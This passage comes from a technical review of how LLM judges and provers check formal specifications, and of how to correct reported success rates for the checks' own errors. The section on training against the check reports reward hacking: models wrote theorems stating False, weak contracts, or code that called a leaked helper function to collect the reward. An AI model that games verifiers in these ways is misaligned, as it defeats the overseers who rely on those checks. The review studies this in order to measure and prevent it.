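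Disagreement can also occur when the description is clear. The text of `can_arrange` says when to return -1, and the model still produced conflicting specifications. A system cannot tell from disagreement alone whether the description is ambiguous, but asking the author the same question can resolve either case. For `can_arrange`, asking whether -1 is acceptable for [6,0,1,2,3] would be enough to eliminate the specification that won the vote.

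Acar and Goldweber show how to find the case that two translations disagree on when one is stricter than the other. One of their rules requires all methods (the operations a web service offers) to have logging enabled. Four of ten translations accepted a service with no methods at all, while three required at least one. The solver reduces the difference to a single formula, "there are no methods", which an engineer can turn into a question. Amazon treats a service without any logging as a violation, so the vote rejected the correct interpretation, which was that of the three stricter translations.

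## How errors in the check distort the result

Researchers often report the share of specifications that pass a check as if it were the share that are faithful, but false acceptances raise the pass rate and false rejections lower it. Expert verdicts on a small sample can show roughly how much the two shares differ.

### Correcting a success rate with an audit

The simplest correction uses the share of accepted specifications that experts consider faithful and the share of rejected ones that they consider faithful.

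true rate ≈ (share accepted × share of acceptances confirmed) + (share rejected × share of rejections judged faithful)

The *Beyond Compilation* audits by Zhang and colleagues checked both acceptances and rejections of their translation agent's output. Out of 227 statements, the judges accepted 131 translations and rejected 67 that compiled. The other 29 did not compile and count as unfaithful. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 sampled acceptances (95.7%), and reviewers judged 13 of the 67 rejected translations to be faithful (19.4%).

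131/227 × 0.957 + 67/227 × 0.194 = 0.552 + 0.057 = 0.61

About 61% of the translations were therefore faithful, compared with the 57.7% that the judges accepted. The correction is small partly because the roughly six false acceptances offset about half of the 13 false rejections.

The reviewers checked every rejection, so sampling error comes only from the 61 acceptances that the expert did not see. Allowing for those gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 62%. The interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

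### Correcting with the check's own error rates

A second method comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. It uses two properties of the check:

- *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of faithful specifications that the check accepts.
- *Specificity*, q₀, is the share of unfaithful specifications that it rejects.

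If a share θ of the specifications is faithful, the check accepts q₁ of those and 1 − q₀ of the rest. The total share accepted is p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of faithful specifications, rejects 70% of unfaithful ones, and accepts 66% overall. Correcting for these errors, the share of specifications that are faithful is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. Lee and colleagues point out that the raw score is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With these error rates, the raw score is correct only for a system that is faithful 75% of the time.

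The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over the first formula when researchers audit one system and use the results to correct the score of another. In the earlier example, a judge makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. On the system whose translations are 30% unfaithful, experts would confirm 95.5% of the judge's acceptances and find 20.6% of its rejections faithful. On a better system, with 1% of translations unfaithful, the same judge would accept 89.2%. Using the first system's audit, the first formula gives an estimate that 87% of the better system's translations are faithful, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct figure of 99%.

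The first formula fails here because the share of rejections that are correct depends on how many errors there are to find, while sensitivity and specificity do not. Lee and colleagues simulated a system with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the accuracy of the expert-labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, though the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

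### How many expert verdicts are enough?

In the audit of the Aristotle system, reviewers confirmed 10 of 13 rejections, or 77%. For a proportion p out of n cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval here is 50% to 92%, so about 8 to 50 of 100 similar rejected specifications could be faithful. If reviewers had confirmed 100 of 130 rejections, the interval would be 69% to 83%.

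The judges matched the human majority on 54 of 59 outputs. The interval for that rate is 82% to 96%, which easily includes the rate for a rule that accepts everything that compiles. The judges and that rule disagreed on only seven outputs, and the judges were right about four of them, so this audit can't show that the judges improved on the compiler.

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs even more labels, because it divides any error in the numerator by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Statisticians call this quantity *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts faithful and unfaithful specifications equally often. With m₁ faithful and m₀ unfaithful specifications in the labelled sample, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

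√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / J

The table applies this to the example above, with 1,000 outputs to evaluate and 200 expert verdicts to spend.

| Use of the 200 verdicts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Grade 200 outputs of the system and ignore the judge | ±7 points |
| Audit a sample of the judge's acceptances and rejections on the system | ±6 points |
| Label 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful outputs from elsewhere, then apply Rogan-Gladen | ±10 points |

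In this example, the correction is less precise than using the experts alone. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to make the correction more precise, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs for free. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right about 85% of the time if the system it grades is right half the time, and about 93% of the time if the system is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough. The correction saves expert time mainly when researchers can use one set of labels for many systems.

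### When error rates do not carry over

Aristotle's audit shows that reusing the judges' error rates from one agent can make the estimate for another worse. The judges accepted 44 of Aristotle's 47 faithful outputs and rejected 10 of its 12 unfaithful ones, a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 83.3%. Correcting the other agent's 57.7% with these rates gives 53%. The direct audit gave 61%, so the correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

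Most of the discrepancy comes from specificity, which was about 94% on the agent's own outputs. Chance could explain the difference between that figure and 10 out of 12 (83%), which has a Wilson interval of 55% to 95%. The agent's corrected success rate varies from 26% to 60% over that interval.

Specificity and sensitivity can also differ between systems for real reasons. Specificity depends on the kinds of errors a system makes, because the criterion rejects every output that does not compile but can accept one with a misplaced quantifier. Sensitivity depends on the system's style. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected correct but unusual Lean from newer models.

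*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the danger with two small models that answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) and somewhat better at grading Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
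|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the estimate much worse, but its narrow interval made it look reliable. Using separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the experts' average and uses the judge only to adjust it, so a bad judge distorts the estimate less. Its estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead.

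Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference. Even when that difference is small, shared error rates can distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, but using shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Sometimes a bad correction is obvious because the result is impossible. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), corrected accuracies came out above 100% because the error rates came from harder cases than the ones being corrected. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity based on only three labels pushed three of four corrected rates below zero. An error of 20 points can't be spotted this way if the corrected rate stays between 0% and 100%.

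### Adding another check

So far the check has only measured the specifications. Many systems also use checks to decide when to stop revising a draft, so a mistaken verdict can change which specification the user gets. The theory by Xu and colleagues covers this case, in which a model writes a draft that is tested with several checks, then revises it until every check passes or the budget runs out.

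In the paper, a "positive" is a rejection, just as a positive medical test is one that finds a disease. A "false positive" is therefore a false rejection, and a "false negative" is a false acceptance.

Xu and colleagues first ask what happens when someone adds a check. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong specification that passed every check, and let c be the share for which it returns a correct one. On these returned specifications, the new check wrongly rejects a share f of the correct ones and wrongly accepts a share m of the wrong ones. If the model would write the same drafts in the same order either way, then

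m × w ≤ new share of wrong returns ≤ w + c × f

Suppose the system returns 100 wrong and 600 correct specifications for 1,000 problems, and nothing passes for the other 300. The new check falsely rejects 5% of the correct specifications and falsely accepts 30% of the wrong ones:

- It lets through 30 of the 100 wrong specifications. If no other wrong draft ever passes, wrong returns fall from 10% to 3%.
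- It stops the other 70, but a later draft for each of those problems may also be wrong and pass. It also stops 30 correct specifications, and later wrong drafts may replace those too. In the worst case, wrong returns rise to 130, or 13%.

An extra check can therefore increase the number of wrong specifications that users receive, unless it never rejects a correct one. The worst case is unlikely because it requires every replacement to be wrong. It also assumes that the drafts are fixed, but real systems show the model why a check failed, which changes what it writes next.

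### How revision damages a correct specification

A false rejection puts a correct draft back into revision, where the next version may be worse. Xu and colleagues prove that a wrong version can then replace the correct one in only three ways:

1. The revision changes the meaning in a way that no check covers.
2. A check covers that kind of change but misses it.
3. The system keeps the new version because the prover reports fewer errors, even if a judge objects to its meaning.

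The third route exists because their system replaces the old version with any version that gets further with the prover, regardless of the judges' verdicts.

They tested the theory on mathematics in Lean (ProofNet and miniF2F) and on everyday and synthetic reasoning in Isabelle, another proof assistant (e-SNLI and ProntoQA). The system had four checks based on the prover and four based on a language model, and could revise each draft up to five times. Annotators then judged 25 problems from each dataset:

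| Dataset | Correct first drafts | Correct final versions | Fixed by revision | Spoiled by revision | Correct first drafts that a check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 13 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| miniF2F | 15 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| e-SNLI | 11 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| ProntoQA | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Revision helped overall on three datasets and made no difference on ProntoQA, where every first draft was already correct. Most of the 25 wrongly rejected drafts were still correct after revision. Revision made two of them incorrect, which is too few to estimate a rate, since 2 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 25%.

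The researchers also traced 13 cases from the full datasets in which a revision lost the original meaning, none of which took the first route. In 10 of them, including all eight from e-SNLI, the relevant judges reported no new problem. In one of these, the model added the assumption that someone in the text was human, and the judge responsible for catching such additions did not flag it. The other three were in Lean, where the system kept a version because it satisfied the prover better, even though judges had flagged new problems in two of the three.

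How much each check helped depended on the dataset, as shown by removing one check at a time. Without the check that compares each formal statement with its source sentence, wrong returns on ProofNet rose from 9.0% to 15.2%, while on e-SNLI they went up from 10.7% to 28.0%. Removing the check on the chain of reasoning raised them to 30.4% on ProofNet, where that check mostly relayed errors the prover had found, but only to 13.0% on e-SNLI, where a language model made all of the check's decisions. On e-SNLI, removing it also raised the share of problems that passed the remaining checks from 50% to 64%.

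These percentages come mostly from the DeepSeek judge that missed most of the unfaithful translations on ProofNet. Its J there is only 0.25, so a correction would multiply any error in its score by four. Comparisons between versions of the system are more informative than the percentages, provided the judge is about equally unreliable on each version.

### Training a model to pass the check

Training a model on a check's verdicts can expose the check's weaknesses far faster than ordinary use. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to translate mathematics into Lean. The models learned from rewards for their own attempts, and a translation earned a reward only if it compiled and a language model judged it consistent with the source.

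Without the judge, the model learned to write a theorem that states `False`, whatever the problem. All its outputs compiled, but none was consistent with its source. Without the compiler, the model copied English from the problem into its answer. The judge approved 75% of these outputs, but only 0.3% compiled.

The researchers found no evidence that the model trained with both rewards exploited the judge. In a sample of its compiling translations, people accepted 38.8% and a Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. This gap of about 12 points was similar for a model trained without these rewards. The result is only partly reassuring, because DeepSeek-V3 had provided the main training rewards, and a trick that worked only on DeepSeek-V3 might not have affected Qwen's verdicts.

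A model can exploit a prover just as easily when the prover supplies the reward. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that learned to write weak Dafny contracts because any program can satisfy them, and adds a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference. *SpecRL* gives no reward for contracts that are always true or that exclude every input, because these could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

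In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model wrote programs for specifications it was given, some of which were faulty. One specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so a program could earn the full reward by calling that function. The verifier made no errors, because the programs did meet their specifications.

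Choosing among several attempts has a similar effect without any training. If a judge rejects 92.2% of wrong translations and a system generates eight wrong ones, the chance that the judge rejects them all is 0.922⁸, or about 52%. Huang and colleagues give this figure for miniF2F and 16% for ProofNet. Both are the judge's specificity raised to the eighth power, which is correct only if its mistakes are independent. If it tends to make the same mistake on similar translations, the real chance of rejecting all eight would be higher.

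Compiler feedback can also lead a model away from the intended meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that their judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the share of compiling translations that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%, and eight statements that had passed without feedback failed with it. Across all the set-ups with feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, so repeated revision may explain only part of this drop.

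### Screening judges without an answer key

Every correction above relies on expert labels. Without them, disagreement between judges can still prove that some verdicts are wrong. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 specifications, one of them is wrong each time. Together they made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one judge made 15 or more, and they cannot both be 90% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two possible verdicts. The paper applies it to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, each graded "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" by GPT-4 and by a group of researchers. The totals alone proved that at least one grader was at most 50% accurate on at least one kind of case, whatever the right answers were. The method never raises a false alarm, but it cannot identify the faulty grader, and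 it raises no alarm when two graders share the same mistake.

A related approach is to keep the LLM judges whose scores resemble those of other judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested this while building a coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared small local judges with two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured its own model family. On six of seven measures, two of the three local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The screening also exposed practical faults, such as answers that had been cut off. But the final stage, in which experts grade the answers independently, has not taken place, and DeShong and colleagues say only this stage can validate a judge.

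Agreement among LLM judges can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, three LLM judges from different companies ranked three set-ups in the same order on every criterion. Human annotators produced the same order overall, but at a finer level, even the judge closest to the human ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with it.

Planted errors give more direct evidence with little effort. Huang and colleagues had a language model alter correct Lean statements, for example by dropping a condition, and measured how often a judge rejected the altered versions and accepted unaltered reference translations. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 93.5% of the altered statements and accepted 76.8% of the references. The 76.8% probably understates how often it accepts correct statements, because many of ProofNet's references are themselves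 wrong.

The first figure may be too optimistic. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a newer DeepSeek model rejected only about 28% of the unfaithful ProofNet translations that annotators had found. The two results are not directly comparable because the judges, prompts and samples all differed, but planted errors may well be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. A better test set would also include unfaithful translations that experts caught in earlier audits.
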